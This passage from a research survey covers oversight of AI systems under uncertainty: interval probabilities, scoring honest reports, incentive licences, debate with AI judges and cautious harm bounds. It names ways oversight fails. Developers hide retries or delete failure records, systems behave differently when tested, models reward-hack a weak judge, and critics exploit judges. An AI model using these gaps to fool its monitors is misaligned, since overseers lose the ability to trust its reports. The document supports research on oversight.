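When the range includes the break-even point, its effect depends on what the regulator would otherwise have done. A regulator that took the pass at face value would have put the probability of danger at 2.3% and deployed. If it instead reports 2.2% to 10.5% and follows maximin, it delays, so the range changes the action. A regulator that would have reported 6.6% would have delayed anyway. Under a permissive rule, the range shows only that the evidence hasn't settled the matter, and the regulator's values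 or the legal default will determine the action.

A range can also rule out one action without choosing between the rest. Suppose the retest that reveals the truth reduces the value of the outcome by 0.6 instead of 0.1. Retesting is then worth between 0.30 and 0.38, which is better than delaying under every distribution, so every rule excludes delaying without a retest. Deploying at once is better than retesting only if the probability of danger is below 3%. A regulator that trusted the figure of 2.3% would therefore deploy, a maximin regulator would retest, and a regulator that followed E-admissibility could do either.

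## Rewarding evaluators and developers for honest reports

The decision rules above take the range as given, but an evaluator has to report it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts ranges as calibrated if, over many forecasts, the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If an evaluator reports 2.2% to 10.5% for each of 1,000 systems, between 22 and 105 of them should prove dangerous. An evaluator who reports 0 to 1 every time always passes this check. Grünwald and Halpern also found ordinary calibration a very weak requirement for sets of probabilities, so they ask for reports as narrow as calibration allows.

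A regulator could refuse to pay for a range of 0% to 100%, but evaluators could then report 0.1% to 99%, which is almost as uninformative. The regulator needs a reward that is highest when evaluators report the range they actually believe.

### Why one probability is easy to reward

For a single probability, the Brier score does this. The evaluator reports a probability of danger, q. Once the truth is known, the evaluator pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the system was dangerous and q² if it was safe. An evaluator who believes the probability is p expects to pay:

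p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning every dishonest report has a worse expected score than the honest one. The squares are essential, because if the penalty were simply 1 − q or q, an evaluator who believed 6.6% would expect a penalty of 0.123 for reporting it and only 0.066 for reporting zero.

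The incentive can still be weak. Suppose the evaluator pays the regulator a million dollars times the Brier penalty. If the evaluator believes the probability is 6.6% but reports 4.5% to bring a system under a 5% threshold, its payment rises by an average of $441. A developer who chooses its own evaluators could easily make up for that by promising more work. The regulator also has to find out the truth about the systems it rejects. Otherwise an evaluator could avoid penalties by reporting high probabilities for doubtful systems, so that nobody deploys them.

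### Why no score does the same for a range

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extended the Brier score to forecasters who state a lower and an upper probability. In 2012 they proved that no continuous numerical score for such forecasts is strictly proper.

An argument by Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, makes the obstacle easy to see. Suppose a score agrees with the Brier score on single probabilities, and charges an evaluator who reports "2.2% to 10.5%" a penalty of 0.88 if the system is dangerous. A report of 6.2% has the same penalty in that case, and a penalty of 0.0038 if the system is safe. The range must also have some penalty if the system is safe:

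- If it is more than 0.0038, nobody should report the range, because 6.2% never does worse and sometimes does better.
- If it is less than 0.0038, nobody should report 6.2%, even if they believe it.
- If it is exactly 0.0038, the range and 6.2% always have the same score, so the evaluator has no reason to prefer either.

Schoenfield's proof assumes that accuracy is measured by a number, and that this measure extends a continuous measure for single probabilities and keeps the same best and worst scores. It also assumes that no coherent state of belief, precise or imprecise, is dominated, meaning that no other state is at least as accurate whatever the truth and more accurate in some case. The proof covers only questions with two possible answers. Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, use further assumptions to extend the result to questions with more answers. They also find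 that for many imprecise states, there is a precise state that is certain to be more accurate.

Some defenders of ranges reply that the accuracy of a range shouldn't be a single number. Schoenfield answers them with a second argument, about a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 5% and 95%. If accuracy depends only on a person's confidence in each answer and on which answer is true, then a range centred on one half is equally accurate after heads and after tails, and so is a precise probability of one half. If the range were more accurate than the precise probability after heads, it would also be more accurate after tails, and would dominate it. This argument relies on the range being symmetric around one half, so it doesn't apply to a range like 2.2% to 10.5%.

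She concludes that if evidence ever requires a range, accuracy alone cannot be the reason. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* is more favorable to ranges, since some measures of accuracy recommend them when combined with certain decision rules.

### Which assumption to give up

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, prove that six assumptions contradict each other:

- A state of belief can be a set of probabilities.
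- Its inaccuracy is a number.
- That number depends only on the belief and the truth.
- Similar beliefs have similar inaccuracy.
- If a belief is rational, so is any other that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
- Rational people regard only their own belief as rational.

Without the fourth assumption, the score would have to jump almost everywhere, and allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give up the last assumption, so that people must regard their own belief as rational but may regard others as rational too. Many scores then become possible, but those that meet a few further conditions, such as giving a better score to a belief closer to the truth, all treat a range as if it were one probability inside it. For example, a score based on the midpoint is the same for a report of 0 to 1 as for a report of one half. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept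 that such a score is useless for getting people to reveal their ranges.

They don't think this counts against ranges, because the usual arguments for ranges concern the quality of the evidence. In their example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore side whiskers, while another person believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. The two beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but the historian has far better grounds. A regulator can assess evaluators' grounds directly by requiring them to submit their calculations and state what they assumed about selection. A reviewer can check whether assuming "at most two retries" gives a range of 2.2% to 5.4% without waiting to see whether the system causes harm.

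### Linking the score to a decision

Ranges can matter to the people who act on them even if they don't improve accuracy. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) therefore score a forecast by the loss to a decision-maker who follows it. They assume that the decision-maker guards against the worst case, and they judge the forecaster by the worst expected loss over a set of probabilities that could have produced the data. In the model they focus on, each case can have a different probability, as with tosses of differently biased coins.

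This rewards reports that lead to good decisions, but it can't verify every detail of a range. In the earlier deployment example, a maximin regulator delays whenever the upper end of the range is above 4.8%. The reports "2.2% to 10.5%", "10.5%" and "0 to 1" all lead to delay, so they get the same score. Fröhlich and Williamson add that a forecaster who doesn't know the loss function may need to report a range. An evaluator writing for several regulators with different thresholds is in that position. They also found that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, so an overseer may have to choose between the best score and calibration.

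*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) first shows why the decision-maker has to be involved. Suppose a score is proper, meaning that an honest report has at least as high an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the evaluator's set. An evaluator who believes the probability of danger is exactly 5% must then do at least as well by reporting 5% as by reporting 0 to 1. An evaluator whose range is 0 to 1 must do at least as well by reporting that range as by reporting 5%, at every probability in the range, including 5%. The two reports therefore have the same expected score when the probability is 5%.

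The same reasoning applies to every other probability. But the report "0 to 1" has one fixed penalty if the system is dangerous and another if it is safe, so its expected penalty is a straight line when plotted against the probability of danger, p. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for honest single probabilities is p(1 − p), which is a curve. Singh and colleagues prove that the two can match at every probability only if the score does not depend on the report.

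Their solution is for the decision-maker to announce in advance how it will turn a range into a choice, for example by averaging or by using the worst case. The evaluator then receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision-maker gains. Under this scheme, no report is better for the evaluator than an honest one, but others can be equally good. If the regulator announces that it will use the midpoint, an evaluator can report only the midpoint and earn just as much as by reporting the full range.

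To prevent this, the decision-maker announces several methods with their probabilities, and picks one at random after receiving the report. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin to choose between the lower and upper ends of the reported range, then applies the Brier score to the chosen end. The table shows the extra expected penalty for an evaluator whose range is 2.2% to 10.5%, and who calculates the expected penalty for each outcome of the toss using the corresponding end of that range.

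| Report | Extra penalty if the coin picks the lower end | Extra penalty if it picks the upper end | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2% to 10.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.35% (the midpoint) | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 2.2% to 4.8% | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0005 | 0.8010 | 0.4008 |

The honest range is now the only one with no extra penalty, and the vacuous range is by far the worst. The general theorem assumes that every way of weighting the distributions in the set has some chance of being picked, and that each probability has exactly one best action. A regulator that can only deploy or delay doesn't meet the second condition, because every range below 4.8% leads it to deploy. It would need a finer choice, such as how many users to allow in a trial.

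The theorem also depends on the evaluator adopting whichever rule the regulator picks for resolving uncertainty. An evaluator who privately settled on 6.6% would report 6.6% for both ends. One who always followed maximin would report 10.5% for both, because the expected penalty is highest when the probability of danger is at its upper end. The method therefore reveals the ranges of evaluators who adopt the regulator's rule, but it can't make other evaluators adopt it.

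This work is also not yet ready for practical use. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest recent research on scoring credal sets as mainly theoretical and lacking a complete procedure for determining which score to use or how cautious the decision-maker is.

### Scores for statistical intervals

Statisticians already have good ways to score interval forecasts. For a 90% interval, a common penalty is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Suppose an evaluator's 90% interval is that a system will fail on 40 to 60 of its next 1,000 requests. If it fails on 55, the penalty is 20, the width of the interval. If it fails on 65, the penalty is 120, because the outcome misses the interval by 5 and that adds 100.

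Raising the upper end by one request always loses the evaluator one point but saves 20 points if the number of failures turns out to be higher still, so it is worth doing only if the chance of that is above 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side. Evaluators gain nothing by making the interval wider or narrower than they believe it should be.

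This works because the number of failures can fall inside or outside the interval. But a system is either dangerous or safe, which corresponds to a probability of 1 or 0, and neither lies between 2.2% and 10.5%. A regulator could instead wait for an audit to reveal the selection rule, calculate the posterior under that rule, and check whether the range contained it. To choose the best width, however, the evaluator would need to know how likely that posterior was to fall above or below the range, which requires a probability for each selection rule. An evaluator who had those probabilities could average over the rules and report a single probability of danger.

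A more promising option is to reward statements that are conditional on an audit's findings. In the running example, an evaluator could report a 2.3% probability of danger if the log shows that the system passed on its first run. Every distribution in the set gives this figure, so the regulator can apply the ordinary Brier score when the log shows a first-run pass. If the log shows a retry, the probability of danger still depends on which developers retry, so the regulator again has to score a range.

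### Licences that only compliant developers want

Developers usually know more about their systems than a regulator does. A regulator can use this by offering terms that are profitable only for developers whose systems meet its standard. Suppose developers know whether their systems are dangerous, pay a fee to take the test once, and earn 100 if the system passes. In the running example, dangerous systems pass 20% of the time and safe ones 95%, so their developers expect to earn 20 and 95 before the fee. With a fee of 30, developers of dangerous systems would lose money on average and not apply, while developers of safe systems still would.

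Secret retries weaken this. If one fee covers five hidden attempts, developers of dangerous systems expect to earn 67, so the fee must be at least 67 to deter them. With unlimited attempts, developers of safe and dangerous systems both expect to earn 100, so no fee can separate them.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which rules a regulator can enforce in this way. The regulator sees only how a system behaves on a sample of tests. Each system has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of every possible test result. A developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the developer may earn after each result, up to a cap. The menu works perfectly if it meets two conditions:

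- A developer whose system breaks the rule never expects to earn more than the fee, whichever licence it picks.
- A developer whose system meets the rule can always find a licence with which it expects to earn more than the fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the evidence distributions that break the rule form a credal set. Here the credal set describes what the rule forbids, rather than anyone's state of belief. The important requirement is convexity, which means that any random mixture of two failing systems must also fail.

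### How a mixture defeats a checklist

Suppose a rule requires a system to give harmful answers to fewer than 1% of questions about biology and fewer than 1% of questions about hacking. A developer has two models, and each fails one item:

| System | Harmful answers on biology | Harmful answers on hacking | Meets both limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1.6% | 0% | No |
| Model B | 0% | 1.6% | No |
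| A or B, picked at random for each question | 0.8% | 0.8% | Yes |

The developer has improved neither model, but the mixture meets both limits. The regulator cannot solve this with a better menu of licences, because the mixture's expected earnings under any licence are the average of A's and B's. If the mixture's expected earnings exceed the fee, so do those of at least one of the two models. So the regulator has to either let in a failing model or keep out a system that meets the rule.

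Checklists often have this problem because a system breaks the rule by failing any single item. The forbidden set is then the union of one set per item, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. Rules about the worst-served group of users can have the same problem. A limit on one average, such as the overall rate of harmful answers, avoids it because mixing two systems above the limit always gives another system above the limit.

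A cautious regulator can forbid the convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains everything the checklist forbids. In the example, the hull includes every system whose two rates add up to 1% or more. Forbidding it excludes the mixture, whose rates add up to 1.6%, but also a single model with a rate of 0.6% on each topic, which comfortably meets both limits. If meeting this stricter standard is expensive, it could keep out many developers the regulator did not mean to exclude.

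Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the checklist with a related rule that forbids a convex set, such as a limit on a weighted average. But if the average of the two rates must be below 1%, Model A qualifies by itself, despite its record on biology. A regulator could also license the two topics separately, since each limit forbids a convex set. This would work only if developers can stop a model licensed for one topic from answering questions about the other.

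### Testing the licences

In the first experiment, the regulator banned three distributions over three possible results. Each distribution gave a different result a probability of 30% and the other two 35% each. A developer mixed the distributions equally, which gave each result a probability of one third. A regulator that compared the mixture with each banned distribution separately granted a licence, but one that tested it against the whole credal set did not.

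The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images that a model has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. One developer had trained its model in the usual way, and the other had used a method that concentrates on the groups of images where the model does worst. The entry fee was 15 and the cap on earnings was 250. After a warm-up of 300 images, the second developer's licence grew to the cap, while the first could not recover its fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

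This test was fairly easy for the regulator because it had built its forbidden set by mixing the first developer's kind of model with random guessing. A real regulator would rarely have such a good description of the systems it wanted to exclude.

The third experiment used no explicit list of forbidden distributions and let developers bet on their own compliance. Suppose the rule requires a pass rate above 90%. The licence starts at the value of the fee, and each test result changes its value. With one possible stake, a pass multiplies the value by 1.1 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. If a system's pass rate is exactly 90%, the licence keeps its value on average, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At a lower pass rate it loses value on average, and at 97% it gains an average of 7% per test. Developers can choose smaller stakes, which make the value rise less after a pass and fall less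 after a failure.

Singh and colleagues used bets of this kind to enforce a limit of 0.6 on the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Developers entered the market only when their system's gap was below about 0.45, so some whose systems met the limit stayed out. The bets used the difference between one prediction from each group, which overstates the true gap. If the predictions are independent, a true gap of 0.5 gives an average difference of 0.58, which is so close to the limit that betting earns very little. The method still deterred developers whose systems exceeded the limit, which matters more if wrongly admitting a system is worse than wrongly excluding one.

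The guarantees assume that developers maximise their expected earnings and know how their systems behave. A developer that enjoys risk, or gains prestige from a licence, might enter even when it expects to lose money. Singh and colleagues also warn that entry fees could strengthen large companies, which can afford them more easily than new competitors.

The regulator must also obtain a fair sample of the system's behaviour. If someone deletes records of failures, or the system detects tests and behaves differently during them, a forbidden distribution of behaviour can look like a permitted one.

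## AI judges and arguments supplied by AI systems

An opponent with access to the log might recover a test record that somebody deleted, which fees and licences cannot do. Both the opponent and the adviser that picks evidence for the overseer could be AI systems, and the judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers have mostly compared two arrangements. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy.

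### What an opponent adds

In the running example, a regulator that sees one pass and knows nothing about retries has a range of 2.2% to 10.5%. Suppose an opposing AI system now searches the developer's log and shows the regulator any failed run it finds. Let d be the chance that it finds a failed run when there is one. At the upper end of the range, only developers of dangerous systems retry. Then 20% of dangerous systems pass at once, and the other 80% get through only if the opponent misses the failure. The highest selection ratio is therefore:

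(0.2 + 0.8(1 − d)) / 0.2 = 5 − 4d

| Chance that the opponent finds a failed run | Highest selection ratio | Probability of danger after a pass and no objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 | 2.2% to 10.5% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.2% to 6.6% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2.3% to 3.2% |
| 100% | 1 | 2.3% |

The opponent does the same work as the random audits described earlier, so the same 69% detection rate would meet the 5% threshold.

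A second opponent helps only if it finds failures that the first one misses. If two opponents each miss half of the failures independently, together they miss a quarter. The highest ratio is then 2 and the upper end is 4.5%. If they are copies of one model and always miss the same failures, the upper end stays at 6.6%. Both sides may also have a reason to omit the same fact. For example, two systems arguing over which version of a product to release could both leave out a flaw that the versions share.

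An opponent is also of little use if the judge can't check its claims. If it can allege a failed run whether or not one happened, the allegation isn't evidence of danger. Milgrom and Roberts avoided this problem by assuming that the parties' evidence was verifiable. Long arguments make checking harder, although in theory a judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the smallest number of bits of a debate transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. It concludes that even complex tasks may need only minimal human judgement, though somebody still has to direct the judge to the right bits.

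### The experiments of 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the AI debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotes were genuine. In the consultancy version, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

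| Help the judge received | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also had the AI systems write as many as sixteen versions of an argument and submit the most persuasive one, much as a developer might submit its best test run. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because advisers arguing for wrong answers gained more from it. Human judges who believed a wrong adviser usually did so because they had failed to draw out the key quotes. Wrong verdicts in debates usually occurred because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, which means that debater's d in the table above was too low.

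Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks of 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and images, with AI judges only. Judges again reached better verdicts with debate than with a single adviser. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiment may therefore have come from debaters revealing hidden text rather than from better reasoning. If so, debate may do little to make up for a judge's lack of skill, but revealing hidden evidence is what an overseer needs when a developer is selective about what it shows.

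Kenton and colleagues also studied advisers that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. These advisers chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but the judges found them equally convincing when they were wrong, so persuading the judge was no evidence that the adviser was right. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judges were much better at spotting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

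### Newer results

Later experiments show more clearly when an opponent helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI critics examine answers to programming and logic problems. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that a single critique produced almost all the benefit, so an overseer may not need rebuttals.

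Training makes it harder for a judge to stay reliable, because the system can learn which arguments that particular judge accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. In early trials the critic also exploited the judge, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but could also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

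In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The results for AI judges varied widely. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. An overseer who wants to use an AI judge should therefore first test it on questions with known answers.

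*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates in which one side exploited a known bias in human judgement. That side won 63% of the verdicts from judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments, but only two of eight from judges who did. The second result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested single AI persuaders and found that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who started with little confidence. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but an overseer usually seeks advice on questions where it lacks that confidence.

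### Judges' confidence

Three of these research groups checked whether human judges knew when they were likely to be right. In the story experiment, judges were at least 75% confident in their debate verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were at least 85% confident in 28% of their verdicts, but only 75% of those were right, so the judges were overconfident. The judges in the story experiment had passed a training phase and could rely on verified quotes, which may explain the difference.

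Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used the Brier score to evaluate judges' assessments of claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views of the disease and half held sceptical ones. Their accuracy was 70% after a debate and 60% after hearing a single adviser. The average Brier penalty was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Always answering "50%" would have given a penalty of 0.25, so the judges did worse than that after hearing one adviser and only slightly better after a debate.

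In all three experiments, judges gave a verdict and a single confidence level rather than a range, so the results don't show whether judges can report posterior ranges or whether an opposing debater narrows those ranges. A confidence of 60% could mean that the judge found the evidence fairly evenly balanced or suspected that some of it was missing. Researchers could test ranges by telling judges which selection rules the debaters might be using, having the debaters follow one chosen at random, and checking whether the judge's range contained the correct posterior under that rule.

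### Prover-estimator debate

A debate over a long argument can fail even when both sides know the argument is wrong. Suppose an AI system claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten groups and claims, for each group, that it contains no factor. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without finding a factor. Both sides may therefore know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but have no feasible way to find out which. In earlier versions of debate, the honest side had to pick the false claim to win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

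Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs. A prover argues for an answer, and an estimator only has to give probabilities:

1. The prover states its answer. The estimator gives a probability for it, and the prover earns more if that probability is higher.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
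3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the larger claim, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the change and loses if it predicted the opposite.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge directly. The person's judgement then replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

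Suppose exactly one of ten smaller claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still conclude that the whole argument fails. To earn much, the prover would have to find a claim where the estimator is badly wrong, but any claim it picks is probably true, as the estimator has already predicted. A flaw that nobody can find therefore now counts against the prover, which made the argument.

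Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this, on average over many questions, with not much more computation than the prover. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each step, so the prover must use only a few.

The opposite guarantee, that an honest prover can win, assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and that its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.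 An argument that needs all twenty of its premises has a ρ of 20, so a 1% chance of error in each premise could add up to a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

The reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover shrinks quickly as ρ and the number of levels grow. When ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the reward is 1/256 of the basic unit. The protocol may reject a true claim if the only available argument is unstable, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

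The protocol helps with arguments that are too long to check, but not with evidence that nobody has. If one of the smaller claims is "the developer ran no other tests" and there is no log, the person at the last step cannot judge it directly. The estimator also gives single probabilities, so it would still need a probability for each possible selection rule.

### A cautious bound on harm

An overseer could also consider every plausible explanation of the evidence and act on the most worrying one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is never below the correct one. Since some theories are far less plausible than others, the method drops the least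 plausible:

- Rank the theories by their posterior probabilities.
- Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
- Report the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

Suppose the regulator in the running example considers two theories about retries. In the first, no developer retries, and the probability of danger after a pass is 2.3%. In the second, only developers of dangerous systems retry, and that probability is 10.5%. If the regulator gave the second theory a probability of 5% before the test, a pass raises it to 5.4%. Averaging over both theories gives a 2.7% probability of danger. With α at 1%, the regulator keeps both theories and reports "at most 10.5%", but with α at 10%, it drops the second and reports "at most 2.3%".

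Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. To be 95% sure of the bound when the true theory had a prior of 5%, the regulator needs an α below 0.25%. If the regulator gave the true theory a prior of zero, the bound is not guaranteed. A regulator that does not know how likely each selection rule is cannot check this condition, whereas conservative updating does not need such priors.

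Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions, where any reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the run. With a very low α, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Values in between performed much like a simple average over the theories. They list limiting the safeguard's excess caution as an open problem.

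The reported bound is the upper probability of a credal set containing the remaining theories. A maximin regulator needs only this bound to choose between deploying and delaying, but can't tell from it whether further investigation could change the decision. Further investigation could change it if the remaining theories give probabilities from 2.3% to 10.5%, but not if they all give 9% or more. Reporting the full range distinguishes these cases and takes almost no extra work, because the regulator already has to calculate every theory's probability to find the highest.

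### Later work on the bound

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. A central part of the proposal is a posterior over theories, which would favour theories that are simple and consistent with the data.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal further. The system it describes would record most sources as claims that somebody made, and treat only things like direct measurements and proofs as facts. It would record a developer's report as "the developer reported a pass" rather than "the system passed". A guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. This check relies on the system's estimate of a single posterior, whereas the 2024 method used the most worrying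 of several theories.

They argue that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a system that causes serious harm by systematically underestimating danger. One assumption is that nobody has adversarially curated the training data. The guarantee is also relative to what the data support, so it doesn't cover hazards the data fail to reveal. A regulator using such a system to assess a developer would still need evidence about what the developer left out.

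## How decision-makers understand and use ranges

The boards, officials and members of the public who receive an overseer's range may never have heard of a credal set, and many would prefer a plain answer, but plain answers can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro's government at about 30%. They told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) use the episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to argue for stating probabilities as numbers.

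The meanings of other phrases vary just as much. People use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has guidelines that define its phrases, such as "exceptionally unlikely" for 0% to 1% (*Words or Numbers?*, 2025), but these help only readers who know them. AI systems also mostly express uncertainty in words (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026), so an overseer should ask an AI adviser for a number.

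### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose when they give coarser numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. The table shows how much this rounding raised the Brier penalty on average.

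| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding worsened the best forecasters' scores most, partly because their penalties were so small to begin with. With two categories, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, so the penalty is at least 0.0625 however the question turns out. Without rounding, a forecaster who gave a 2% chance to an event that didn't happen would have received a penalty of 0.0004. But among forecasters who were not superforecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median result, probably because those forecasts were overconfident.

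A verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" uses only two categories, and even seven can be too few for an overseer. In the running example, rounding the honest 2.3% to the nearest midpoint of seven equal categories gives 7.1%, which is above the regulator's 5% threshold. The official US intelligence categories avoid this because they include one for 1% to 5%, and rounding to them worsened superforecasters' accuracy scores by only 6.1%.

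Reporting a range because of unknown selection is different from rounding. A forecaster who replaces 2.3% with "0% to 33%" discards a better figure. The regulator reports 2.2% to 10.5% because it doesn't know which developers retry, so it has no better figure to report. If it reported the midpoint, 6.35%, it would in effect be assuming that about 47% of developers of dangerous systems retry and that no developers of safe systems do.

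A Bayesian could reply that superforecasters also relied on judgement and their exact numbers still contained information, so an experienced inspector's hunch about retries might be just as useful. It might, but researchers could check which forecasters were accurate because the tournament's questions closed on average 76 days after a forecast. Inspectors could earn similar trust by writing down, before each round of audits, their estimates of how many developers retry.

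### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski, who developed bounds for missing data, criticises advisers for the opposite fault. He calls exact predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. A leading example in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) is the Congressional Budget Office, which tells the US Congress how a bill would affect the budget. In 2017 it predicted that a bill to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office said this was uncertain but gave no range. Manski proposes that it publish a low and a high figure, for example with a 10% chance that the outcome falls below the low figure and a 10% chance that it exceeds the high one.

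Practical people have resisted reporting ranges for decades. When Manski presented early work on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In slides published by Brookings (2014), Manski reported that academics tended to like his proposal for Congress, while people with experience in Washington were sceptical. Some thought members of Congress could not cope with uncertainty, and others thought expressing it could worsen the outcome of political bargaining.

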